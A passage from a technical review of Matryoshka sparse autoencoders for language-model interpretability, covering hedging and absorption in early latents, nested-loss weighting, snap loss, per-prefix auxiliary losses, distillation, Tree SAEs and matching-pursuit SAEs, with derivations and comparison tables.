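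Another measure, which takes less compute, is the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder directions. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 0.94 among the latents they examined at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, and they concluded that hedging did not explain their results. But that value is little evidence for or against hedging, because hedging changes both directions in the same way. The tied latent in the two-feature example has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 despite its tilt. Absorption does lower the similarity, to 0.71 for a parent latent with the encoder $f_1-f_2$ and the decoder $f_1$.

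The size of the decoder bias is another possible measure of the distortion. Hedging affects the bias too, so the bias should shrink as an SAE gains latents. In the SAE that started with 64 latents, it shrank until the dictionary had about 2,000 to 4,000 latents and then grew again, and the researchers could only guess why. In Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, the bias was generally smaller in wider dictionaries, but it also varied with L0. Even if the measure were reliable, it could not distinguish between the prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE, because they all share one bias.

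### From narrow SAEs to Matryoshka prefixes

A separate SAE with 2,048 latents is trained only on its own reconstruction loss, while the first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka SAE are also trained on the losses of the larger prefixes. In the two-feature calculation, the additional losses reduced the tilt from 17 degrees to between 4 and 14 degrees.

A separate narrow SAE therefore probably overstates the distortion in a prefix of the same size. However, the shared sparsity budget could increase the prefix's distortion if it leaves very few prefix latents active, since very low L0 raised the hedging degree of BatchTopK SAEs. No measurements so far show the net effect in a language model.

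A set of publicly released Matryoshka SAEs with very small prefixes would be the best place to look for the distortion. They cover the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B, and each has 32,768 latents in prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The smallest prefix is 1/256 of the dictionary, compared with 1/32 in the main Gemma-2-2B experiment. The developers chose prefixes of 128 and 512, far narrower than the residual stream, to make it easier to study the first features that an SAE learns. They also let the outer losses train the early latents, partly because results from toy models suggested that this would limit hedging.

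The statistics released with the Gemma 2 SAEs are L0 and variance explained. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the standard version explains 73% of the variance at an L0 of 40. These statistics don't show whether hedging occurs, because hedging lowers the error of a small prefix and may add little to the error of the full dictionary. The developers describe one latent from the 128-latent prefix that fires, very noisily, on prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Hedging could cause such noise, but so could other faults, and one latent is not enough evidence to tell which.

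Other work on Matryoshka SAEs doesn't establish how strong the distortion is either. Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with a 128-latent prefix, but scored them on benchmark tasks, not by hedging degree. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that latents within a prefix can remain redundant, composed of several concepts or hard to interpret, which is consistent with hedging but not specific to it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits Matryoshka training with helping the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs detect more useful concepts, but that claim doesn't address how much their early latents mix features.

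*SAE++* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, defines a mismatch for individual prefixes. It simplifies each prefix to a projection onto the space spanned by its decoder directions and compares this space with the one spanned by the concepts the prefix should capture. Measuring this mismatch would require knowing the concepts' directions in advance. These are known for synthetic data such as that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who trained Matryoshka SAEs with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, but not for a language model's activations.

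An experimenter could adapt the hedging degree to Matryoshka SAEs by inserting 64 latents at the end of the smallest prefix, training the extended SAE and an unextended copy on the same tokens, and measuring how far the early latents moved in the directions of the new ones. Keeping the new latents active would require a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found necessary because the small error left by the full dictionary is a poor training signal for dead latents in a small prefix. Many of the new latents would also take over features that already had latents later in the dictionary, so the whole dictionary would have to adjust before the experimenter compared the two SAEs.

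## Can changing the weights of the nested losses remove the distortion?

Changing the weights can reduce the distortion but not remove it. Hedging and absorption push a parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, so some weight can make them cancel for one child feature. But that weight depends on how often the child occurs, and some hedging stays in the decoder. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, putting somewhat less weight on the small prefixes improved several interpretability scores but not all.

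### The balance Matryoshka SAE

Chanin and colleagues gave each prefix's loss its own weight and called the result a *balance Matryoshka SAE*. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \left( \|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\lambda S_m$ is a sparsity penalty, which BatchTopK SAEs do not need. The full dictionary's weight is fixed at 1. Setting every other weight to 0 gives a flat SAE, and setting them all to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE.

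Lowering the weights on the small prefixes should recover some reconstruction accuracy. Let $E$ be the full dictionary's error and $R$ the sum of the smaller prefixes' errors. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise $E + \beta R$ for a small weight $\beta_1$ and a larger weight $\beta_2$. Then $E(\theta_1) + \beta_1 R(\theta_1) \le E(\theta_2) + \beta_1 R(\theta_2)$ and $E(\theta_2) + \beta_2 R(\theta_2) \le E(\theta_1) + \beta_2 R(\theta_1)$. Adding these inequalities gives $R(\theta_2) \le R(\theta_1)$, and the first then gives $E(\theta_1) \le E(\theta_2)$. The full dictionary's error at the optimum therefore never rises when $\beta$ falls.

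The effect on the latents is harder to predict because lower weights also bring back absorption. In the two-feature example, an absorbing parent latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$, and a hedging one has $f_1 + 0.3f_2$. Some weight between those that produce absorption and those that produce hedging should give an encoder with no child component.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on data with one parent and three children, all orthogonal unit vectors. The parent occurred on 25% of samples, and each child occurred on 15% of the samples that contained the parent. The SAE had four latents and one inner prefix, which held only the first latent. With no weight on the prefix loss, the parent latent's encoder had negative child components, as expected from absorption. When the parent latent learned only from the prefix loss, they were positive. With a prefix loss weight of $\beta = 0.25$,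 the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE was nearly perfect.

Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that a balanced loss keeps an SAE close to the true features, but not that training would find them from a random start.

### Why one weight cannot suit every child

The balance did not hold when the children had different frequencies. Chanin and colleagues changed the three probabilities to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 and adjusted $\beta$ by hand. The best value was about 0.17, but the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and showed slight absorption for the rarest.

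A simplified calculation explains this result. Suppose the child occurs on a fraction $r$ of the parent's tokens. The parent latent has activation 1 when the parent is alone and $1+c$ when the child is also present, so $c$ is the child component of its encoder. Its decoder direction is $f_1 + d f_2$. If the child latent corrects the full reconstruction whenever the child is present, the squared error is lowest at approximately

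$$d = \frac{\beta r}{\beta + 1 - r}.$$

With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$, the encoder component is then

$$c \approx d(1-d) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

The first term comes from hedging. The parent latent's decoder already contains a little of the child, so firing the parent more strongly when the child is present lowers the prefix's reconstruction error. The second term comes from absorption. A weaker parent activation lowers the sparsity penalty, and only the prefix's reconstruction error, weighted by $\beta$, counteracts this.

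The hedging term grows with the child's frequency, but the absorption term does not depend on it. A single $\beta$ can therefore make $c$ zero only for children of one frequency. In the first experiment, the formula puts the balance at $\beta = 0.25$ if $\lambda$ is about 0.013. Keeping that value of $\lambda$ gives these predictions for the second experiment:

| Child's share of the parent's tokens | Weight that balances the encoder | Encoder component at $\beta = 0.17$ | Decoder component at $\beta = 0.17$ |
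|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.35 | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.07 | 0.13 |

The signs for the rarest and most common children match what Chanin and colleagues found.

The last column shows that balancing does not remove the decoder component, even when all children are equally common. Absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder, so it cannot cancel the component there. The decoder component is zero only if $\beta$ is zero. In the first experiment it is about 0.03 at the balance point, compared with 0.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.15 when only the prefix loss trains the parent latent. Balancing therefore helps someone who reads a latent's activations more than someone who steers with its decoder direction.

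The balance point also depends on the sparsity penalty. In the formula, a larger $\lambda$ requires a larger $\beta$, so a weight that works at one sparsity level may be wrong at another. For BatchTopK SAEs, it is uncertain whether a lower L0 requires a larger or smaller $\beta$, because a low L0 encourages absorption but can also increase hedging.

### The scores used on Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues then trained balance Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens, using BatchTopK with an L0 of 40. The prefixes had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They fixed the full dictionary's weight at 1 and set the other four weights with a single *multiplier*, the ratio between each prefix's weight and that of the next larger one. At a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest prefix has a weight of $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds at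 each multiplier.

They judged these SAEs by scores that hedging and absorption should both affect, most of them from SAEBench.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept. The experimenter picks the $k$ most relevant latents, trains a simple classifier on their activations and measures its accuracy on new examples. With $k = 1$, the classifier uses a single latent. Absorption stops that latent from activating on some examples of the concept, and hedging makes its activation depend on other concepts. Bussmann and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks covering professions, sentiment, language, code and news.

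**Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data. In one version, every nurse in the training data is a woman, so a classifier meant to recognise professions also learns to rely on gender. The experimenter switches off the latents that encode gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. A high score means a few latents hold the unwanted signal and little else that the task needs.

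**Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, each with its own classifier. The experimenter switches off the latents for one class and compares the drop in accuracy on that class with the drop on the others. An SAE scores well if accuracy drops only on the intended class.

The last two scores depend on how many latents the experimenter removes. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of test results for a flat Gemma Scope SAE, gives an SCR score of 0.28 with ten latents removed, 0.41 with 50 and 0.33 with 100. A ranking of SAEs could therefore change with the number removed.

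The absorption score uses a first-letter task. It counts tokens where a classifier trained on the model's activations correctly identifies the first letter, but the main latents for that letter don't fire and another latent supplies the letter's direction instead. A related score, *feature splitting*, measures how many latents an SAE uses for one letter. Chanin and colleagues count splitting as a fault even when each of the resulting latents is easy to interpret, because the general concept no longer has its own latent.

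They also built a parts-of-speech test from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels. The test covers seven categories: the word "to", prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, determiners, coordinating conjunctions, plural nouns, personal pronouns, and possessive endings. For each category, they looked for the single latent whose activation on a word's last token best identifies the category.

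Parts of speech are a good test for early latents because they are frequent and nearly every more specific concept occurs together with one. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, the post that accompanies the released SAEs with 128-latent prefixes, predicts that absorption will break up part-of-speech latents in a flat SAE and that hedging may damage them in a Matryoshka SAE. SAEBench's probing tasks, such as recognising a profession, involve narrower concepts that need not be in the smallest prefix.

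### Results at different multipliers

A Matryoshka SAE with a multiplier of about 0.75 did better than both a flat SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and its absorption was still low. Chanin and colleagues do not discuss the parts-of-speech result separately from the rest of sparse probing.

The ten seeds matter because the differences on some of these tests are small. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports single-latent probing accuracies of 0.767 for a flat SAE and 0.768 for a Matryoshka SAE with about 16,000 latents, with uncertainties of 0.002 and 0.003. This is not a controlled comparison because their L0s differed, but when scores are this close, a single run of each setting could not reliably show which is better.

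SCR improved at higher multipliers instead. Chanin and colleagues found this strange, since SCR and TPP should measure the same thing, and they could not fully explain it. Hedging may raise SCR scores. Switching off a "female" latent that also contains parts of female names and other correlated features would remove more of the gender signal. TPP counts the damage to every other class, so the same mixing would lower the TPP score. If so, the higher SCR scores would not mean that the latents were cleaner. Comparing SCR scores with the hedging degree of the same SAEs would test this.

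None of these scores measures hedging directly, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement at 0.75 comes from less hedging. The two-feature example suggests the change in the decoder is modest. In that example, the parent latent's tilt depends on the ratio of the total weight of the losses computed without the child latent to the total weight of those that include it. The table gives this ratio and the resulting tilt for a parent in the smallest of five prefixes.

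| Position of the child latent | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 0.75 | Multiplier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group | 0.25 (4°) | 0.12 (2°) | 0.03 (1°) |
| Third group | 0.67 (7°) | 0.32 (5°) | 0.11 (2°) |
| Fourth group | 1.5 (11°) | 0.74 (8°) | 0.29 (4°) |
| Outermost group | 4 (14°) | 2.05 (12°) | 0.94 (9°) |

The ratio plays the same role as $\beta$ in the toy experiment. It rises with the child's position, so the losses computed without a child get more weight if the child is in a later group. This helps if rare children tend to come later, because they need a larger $\beta$ to prevent absorption. A single multiplier can therefore suit children of different frequencies better than the single weight in the toy experiment did. But reducing the multiplier from 1 to 0.75 lowers the largest tilt by only two degrees.

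These angles assume a child that occurs on a quarter of the parent's tokens, so they are illustrations, not estimates for Gemma-2-2B. The best multiplier also comes from one layer of one model at one L0, and Chanin and colleagues identified it using the same scores they used to judge the improvement.

### An earlier test of lower weights

Bussmann and colleagues had already tried lower weights on the small prefixes and decided against them. They weighted each loss in proportion to the number of latents its prefix adds. For example, if three prefixes hold 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each.

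In training runs of 200 million tokens, this version nearly matched BatchTopK on downstream loss, but it did worse than the equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on absorption and SCR. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that equal weights were important for the benefits of nesting.

This seems to contradict the result at 0.75, but the two groups tested different weights. In the five-prefix design, the groups hold 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 17/32 of the dictionary. Dividing each fraction by the last one gives weights on the same scale as those of Chanin and colleagues:

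| Version | Smallest prefix | Second | Third | Fourth | Full dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (multiplier 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Multiplier 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Weighted by group size | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1 |

The weighted version is therefore almost the same as using a multiplier of 0.5. It gives the smallest prefix about a fifth of the weight it would have at 0.75. If the best setting is near 0.75, a multiplier of 0.5 could easily make the model too similar to a flat SAE.

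The studies agree where they can be compared. In both, SCR scores were better with more weight on the small prefixes. Absorption was higher in the weighted version, as the toy experiment predicts. Neither result rules out an improvement in TPP or sparse probing at 0.75.

The best multiplier may also have differed between the two set-ups. The smallest prefix had 2,048 latents in the earlier study and 128 in the later one. Hedging is stronger in narrower SAEs, so a 2,048-latent prefix is a smaller source of distortion than a 128-latent one, and its best multiplier could be closer to 1. The earlier SAEs also had twice as many latents in total and less than half as much training data. A sweep of multipliers at fixed prefix sizes, repeated for several sizes of the smallest prefix, would separate these explanations.

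The earlier test is more informative about fidelity because it shows that lower weights can recover most of the downstream loss caused by nesting, at least in short training runs. The scores in the main comparison of multipliers do not include reconstruction error or downstream loss, so it is unclear how much fidelity an SAE gains at a multiplier of 0.75.

### Stopping the gradients from outer losses

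The opposite approach is to train each latent only on the loss of the smallest prefix that contains it. Bussmann and colleagues did this by stopping gradients. The code still adds each group's contribution to the reconstruction from the smaller prefixes, but it treats that reconstruction as a constant, so the error of a larger prefix trains only the latents in its newest group.

For the early latents, this has much the same effect as an extremely large multiplier, which makes the loss of the smallest prefix outweigh all the others. Chanin and colleagues also treat a detached loss as equivalent to $\beta = \infty$ in their toy experiment. The first 2,048 latents effectively become a separate narrow SAE, except that they share a decoder bias and a sparsity budget with the rest of the dictionary.

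The stop-gradient version had better absorption scores than the standard one at low L0. It did worse on loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR, and Bussmann and colleagues did not pursue it.

Most of these results are what we would expect from hedging. When the outer losses cannot change the early latents, those latents keep the tilt that best suits the small prefix. In the two-feature example, the tilt returns to 17 degrees. Hedging adds positive child components to the encoder, so a parent latent is less likely to stop firing when the child is present, and absorption falls. Later latents must then compensate for early latents that do not adapt to them, which should make the full reconstruction worse. The lower sparse probing score is also consistent with hedging, because a latent that contains parts of several features detects each of them less well.

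The fall in SCR fits less well. If SCR kept improving with more weight on the small prefixes, the stop-gradient version should have scored well. SCR may instead improve up to some multiplier above 1 and then fall. The two groups' SAEs also differ in prefix sizes and training data, so a trend in one group's SAEs may not hold in the other's.

The worse fidelity could also have a cause other than hedging, since stopping gradients prevents the early and late latents from dividing up the reconstruction between them. *SCALAR* (2025) reports a similar failure in a different design, the Staircase SAE, which reuses latents from earlier layers of a language model when reconstructing later ones. When gradients from later layers to the reused latents were stopped, the SAE hardly used those latents and did worse than both the original Staircase SAE and a standard one. This supports training all the latents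 jointly, but it does not show that hedging is the reason.

### Separate weights for individual latents

Since a single weight cannot balance every child, Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent. Ideally, each parent-child pair would have its own coefficient, because a parent may need different weights to balance a common child and a rare one. They left this to future work, and no published study appears to have trained a Matryoshka SAE with weights of this kind.

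The nested loss cannot be used to learn its own weights. Errors are never negative, so training would lower the loss most quickly by setting every inner weight to zero, which gives a flat SAE. Fixing the sum of the weights would not help, because training would then move the weight to the prefix with the smallest error, usually the full dictionary. A learning rule would need some other sign that a latent is balanced, such as a parent encoder with no component along its children. Finding that component requires knowing which latents are parents and children, and the SAE is supposed to discover this.

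Theory is of limited help in choosing the weights, because Zhang and colleagues derived their nested threshold by assuming that an early latent points along the parent, and the weights affect whether it does.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) weights a different kind of nested loss, in SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Its nested losses differ in the number of active latents, not in the size of the dictionary, so a latent can contribute to the sparsest reconstruction wherever it is in the dictionary. One version gives the sparsest levels the most weight (with five levels, the weights would be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1). Compared with equal weights, this improved sparsity without much loss of reconstruction quality. Extra weight on a restricted reconstruction therefore need not reduce fidelity much, but this is only weak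 evidence about a 128-latent prefix, which has too few latents to represent most features.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* trains an SAE on toy data with a combination of two losses, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. The SAE still hedged at first, but it recovered the true features once the coefficient balancing the two losses reached 20. According to the post, the low-L0 loss keeps the high-L0 loss away from a degenerate solution, and the high-L0 loss limits hedging. This is another case in which two losses with opposite faults correct each other, and equal weights were again far from the best choice.

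Another option is to weight the sparsity penalty instead of the reconstruction errors. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into five groups and make the penalty decay exponentially from one group to the next. They argue that a uniform penalty encourages specific features to absorb broader ones. In the calculation above, a smaller $\lambda$ for the parent latent would reduce the absorption term and leave the hedging term unchanged. A lower $\beta$ could then reduce hedging without bringing back as much absorption, but there would be another set of weights to tune.

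## What other repairs have been tried, and what do they cost?

No other repair has clearly fixed the early latents of a Matryoshka SAE trained on a language model. *Snap loss*, a change to the reconstruction loss, removes hedging on toy data but makes no visible difference on Gemma-2-2B. Two newer designs, Tree SAEs and matching-pursuit SAEs, reconstruct better than Matryoshka SAEs at similar sparsity, but Tree SAEs have many dead latents and matching-pursuit SAEs have less interpretable latents. Other researchers have worked on dead latents in the small prefixes and on making the early latents more consistent between training runs.

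### Snap loss

Before they proposed separate loss weights, Chanin and colleagues tried to stop squared error from encouraging the SAE to hedge. They trained an SAE with squared error for part of the run, then switched to the unsquared length of the error vector, $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2$. The switch is meant to "snap" a latent that is already close to a true feature onto that feature.

The two-feature example shows why this can work. For a tied latent at an angle $t$ from the parent towards the child, the average length of the error is

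$$p \sin t + q\,(\cos t - \sin t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 45^\circ.$$

The 17-degree tilt that minimises the average squared error raises the average length of the error from 0.100 to 0.154. A small tilt adds about $p\,t$ to this average on tokens with the parent alone and removes about $q\,t$ on tokens with both features, so it lowers the average length only if the child accompanies more than half of the parent's occurrences. Minimising squared error is like taking a mean, while minimising length is like taking a median. On the parent's tokens, the mean amount of the child is 0.25 and the median is 0.

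With the unsquared loss, a latent that starts in the wrong place can get stuck at a minimum at $f_1+f_2$ if the child accompanies more than a third of the parent's occurrences. Squared error has a single minimum, so Chanin and colleagues use it first to bring the latent near the parent, then switch to the unsquared loss. According to the formulas for the two losses, the latent then moves to the parent if the child accompanies less than 40% of the parent's occurrences, and to $f_1+f_2$ if it accompanies more.

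On toy data with one latent, snap loss recovered the true feature exactly, whether the other feature was a child, positively correlated or anti-correlated. It also removed the missing feature from the decoder bias. Chanin and colleagues then trained a Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents on 20 features, including three parents with three children each. With squared error, the three latents in the smallest prefix each contained parts of the parent's children, and child latents had negative components along their siblings. Both distortions disappeared with snap loss.

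Snap loss failed when correlations were stronger. In a test with 20 correlated features and only five latents, it gave much cleaner latents than squared error when the features without a latent occurred on about 10% of inputs, but not when they occurred on 15%. It also failed for a parent that never occurred without at least one of its 14 children. A latent along such a parent always leaves some error, and adding a little of every child to the latent reduces that error on every token. This is a serious limitation for language, where a feature such as "noun" always occurs with some particular noun.

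On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs trained with squared error, unsquared error and snap loss. The SAEs had 32,768 latents and L0s of 20, 40, 60 and 80, with five random seeds per setting. The three versions were indistinguishable on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and automated interpretability. Chanin and colleagues concluded that hedging in language models is either too large for snap loss to remove or too small to notice. Narrow SAEs have high hedging degrees, so the first explanation is more likely for small prefixes.

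A simpler reason may be that switching to the unsquared loss has little effect when few tokens have an error near zero. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the error vector $e$ is $2e$, and the gradient of its length is $e/\|e\|$, so the two losses push a token's reconstruction in the same direction and differ only in how much weight they give each token. The unsquared loss behaves very differently only where the error is close to zero, as it is for the parent alone in the toy data. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few tokens can have so small an error, because the full dictionary leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 40, and a 128-latent prefix leaves more.

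Snap loss does not seem to reduce reconstruction accuracy. The released Matryoshka SAEs with 128-latent prefixes include a snap-loss version for each of 25 points in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. The snap-loss version explains more variance than the standard version at 21 of these points, and its average advantage over all 25 is 0.3 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, since there is only one SAE of each kind per layer. The comparison also does not test whether the early latents are any cleaner.

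### An auxiliary loss for each prefix

A dead latent adds nothing to any reconstruction, so an SAE with many dead latents is no more accurate than one with a smaller dictionary. Dead latents do the most harm in small prefixes. If 32 latents die in a prefix of 128, the prefix loses a quarter of its capacity, while a full dictionary of 4,096 loses less than 1%. Losing latents should also increase hedging in the prefix, because fewer are left to assign to features.

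The usual auxiliary loss suits dead latents in a small prefix poorly, because it trains them on the small error left by the full dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore give each prefix its own term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m \left\| W_{\text{dec}}^{\mathcal{D}_m} f_{\text{aux},m} - (x-\hat{x}_m) \right\|_2^2, \qquad s_m = \min\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{D}_m|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\,1\right).$$

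Here $\mathcal{D}_m$ is the set of dead latents among those that prefix $m$ adds, and $f_{\text{aux},m}$ contains the largest activations in that set. The code treats the error $x-\hat{x}_m$ as a constant, so this term trains only the dead latents. The factor $s_m$ shrinks the term when few latents are dead.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the new loss on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, 128 of them in the smallest prefix, and L0s from 15 to 45. At the lowest L0, many latents died in BatchTopK SAEs and even more in Matryoshka SAEs. The new loss reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs, mostly at low L0, but some latents stayed dead. These still fire occasionally, but too rarely to count as live, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training settles in poor local minima.

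The factor $s_m$ may also weaken the repair where it matters most. The usual choice of $k_{\text{aux}}$ is half the activation dimension, or 384 in this test. With that value, the term for the 128-latent prefix has at most a third of its full strength, even if every latent in the prefix is dead. With ten dead latents, it has less than 3%.

The remaining dead latents complicate measurements of reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the synthetic features more strongly correlated, every other kind of SAE explained more variance, as one would expect if latents mix correlated features. Matryoshka SAEs did not, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents. Some of the reconstruction gap at low L0 could therefore come from training problems rather than nesting itself. Nobody has shown how much this matters in a language model, because the published tests of the new loss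 use only synthetic data.

### Reusing latents from earlier runs

Two Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same data need not learn the same early latents, so an interpretation of one SAE may not carry over to another. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling look for early latents that stay useful when training starts again. They repeat four steps:

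1. Train a Matryoshka SAE with a small set of latents, the *core*, that takes part in every prefix's reconstruction.
2. Estimate how strongly each latent in the core and the smallest prefix affects the language model's next-token loss.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect.
4. Copy the encoder directions of these latents into the core of a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

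The estimate in the second step is a latent's activation times the slope of the next-token loss along the latent's decoder direction. The latent's score is a high percentile of the absolute value of this product over many tokens, so a latent can score well even if its estimated effect on the loss is large on only a small share of text.

Seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, produced a core of 197 latents that were selected in both of the last two cycles. New SAEs kept using this core throughout training. When a core of the same size had random encoder directions, its latents almost stopped firing, so the selection finds useful directions.

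The SAEs built around the core matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench scores. The clearest gains were in absorption and RAVEL, which tests whether changing some latents can alter one attribute of an entity without altering others. Automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0s.

The frozen encoder directions may explain the lower absorption, because they cannot acquire the negative child component that absorption requires. Freezing would not help with hedging, because copying an early latent's encoder preserves any part of a child it already contains. The new decoder starts from random values, but it trains on the same nested losses that caused hedging. Martin-Linares and Ling did not test for hedging.

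The distilled SAEs explained more variance when the core was larger, but they were compared only with one another, so the results do not establish a gain in fidelity over ordinary Matryoshka SAEs either. In the main version, core latents also do not count towards the sparsity budget, so a larger core can mean more active latents per token. A control that applied the budget to the whole dictionary showed similar trends on the benchmark.

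The main benefit is therefore partial consistency. The encoder biases and decoder directions still change between runs, so a core latent may fire more or less often and add a different direction to the reconstruction. Finding the core also takes seven training runs, although each later SAE takes no more compute to train than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. A substantial number of latents survived from one cycle to the next only at L0 targets of 160 and 320, well above the usual range for SAEs.

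### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general latents to come before specific ones, but it does not record which latent is the parent of which. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, keep the nested losses and add explicit links. Each latent outside the first group gets a parent in an earlier group or an artificial root that is always active. If $a(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$, the latent's final activation is

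$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if latent } a(i) \text{ is active},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This rule prevents the usual form of absorption between a linked pair. If the parent latent stopped firing on the child's tokens, the child latent could not fire there either.

The links are hard to choose in advance, because a child assigned to an inactive parent never fires. Training therefore moves dead children to new parents, at first every 3,000 steps. Each possible parent has a capacity $C_p$, the total reconstruction loss on tokens where it fires. If a parent has $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p/k_p$, and the algorithm assigns children so that the smallest share is as large as possible. This gives more children to parents that fire often or leave large errors. In a run with four groups, 8% of the third group's latents were dead without this step, and almost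 none were dead with it.

Cao and colleagues compared several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, 500 million training tokens and L0s from 32 to 80. They set the number of active latents in each group of the Tree SAE to match the average in the Matryoshka SAE, rounded to a whole number. For matching-pursuit SAEs they fixed only the maximum number of active latents, so the average L0s in those comparisons may not match exactly.

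| Measure, compared with a Matryoshka SAE | Tree SAE | Matching-pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained and downstream loss | better | best of all designs |
| Absorption and feature splitting | about equal | much worse |
| Similarity between latents' directions | slightly higher | much higher |
| Automated interpretability | about equal | worse |

The Tree SAE also reconstructed better than a flat TopK SAE, possibly because its encoder is more flexible. The parent rule can switch off a latent that a linear encoder would have activated by mistake, and a flat SAE has no equivalent. The argument that adding nested losses cannot improve the best possible reconstruction does not rule out this result, because it assumes that both SAEs use the same kind of encoder. Testing a Matryoshka SAE with the parent rule but no reassignment, and a flat SAE with a similarly flexible encoder, would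 help to separate the causes of the improvement.

Cao and colleagues name dead latents as the main drawback. They designed an auxiliary loss for each group, much like the one for Matryoshka prefixes, but in their main experiments they applied it only to the first group, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Reviving dead latents therefore does not always improve fidelity, at least on GPT-2 small. On Gemma-2-2B, they found that a weak auxiliary loss for every group could help.

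The tree makes the dictionary easier to explore, since a user can start from a general latent and look at its children. But not every link is meaningful. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly on nearly all tokens where a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Cao and colleagues therefore count a pair as a true parent and child only if both decoder directions are also among the five most similar to the child concept's direction, which they estimate with a linear classifier. By this measure, Tree SAEs had many more valid pairs than Matryoshka SAEs.

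Hedging can raise this score. In the two-feature example, if the classifier finds the direction $f_1+f_2$ for the child, a faithful parent latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, and one tilted by 17 degrees scores 0.88. If the classifier instead finds $f_2$ alone, the faithful parent scores zero and the tilted one 0.29. The theoretical argument for the Tree SAE has the same problem. It shows that the nested loss pulls the parent's decoder towards the child concept, because the parent must reconstruct that concept without the child latent, and this pull causes hedging. Tree SAEs may therefore recover some lost fidelity while leaving the early latents as distorted as before.

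### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Matching pursuit drops the nested losses entirely and changes how the SAE selects latents. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted it from an older signal-processing algorithm. The encoder starts with the whole activation vector as the residual, $r_0 = x$. At each step it finds the unit decoder direction $d$ with the largest dot product with the residual and subtracts that component:

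$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d^\top r_t)\,d, \qquad \|r_{t+1}\|_2^2 = \|r_t\|_2^2 - (d^\top r_t)^2 .$$

The second equation shows that another step never increases the squared error. A user can therefore trade accuracy for sparsity after training by changing the number of steps, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when it uses a different number of active latents than it did in training. On four vision models, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than the other SAEs at comparable sparsity.

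Costa and colleagues also used a toy hierarchy of 20 features. Flat SAEs showed absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs avoided it but gave sibling features negative components along one another. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered relations both between and within levels, as long as features on the same level did not overlap too much.

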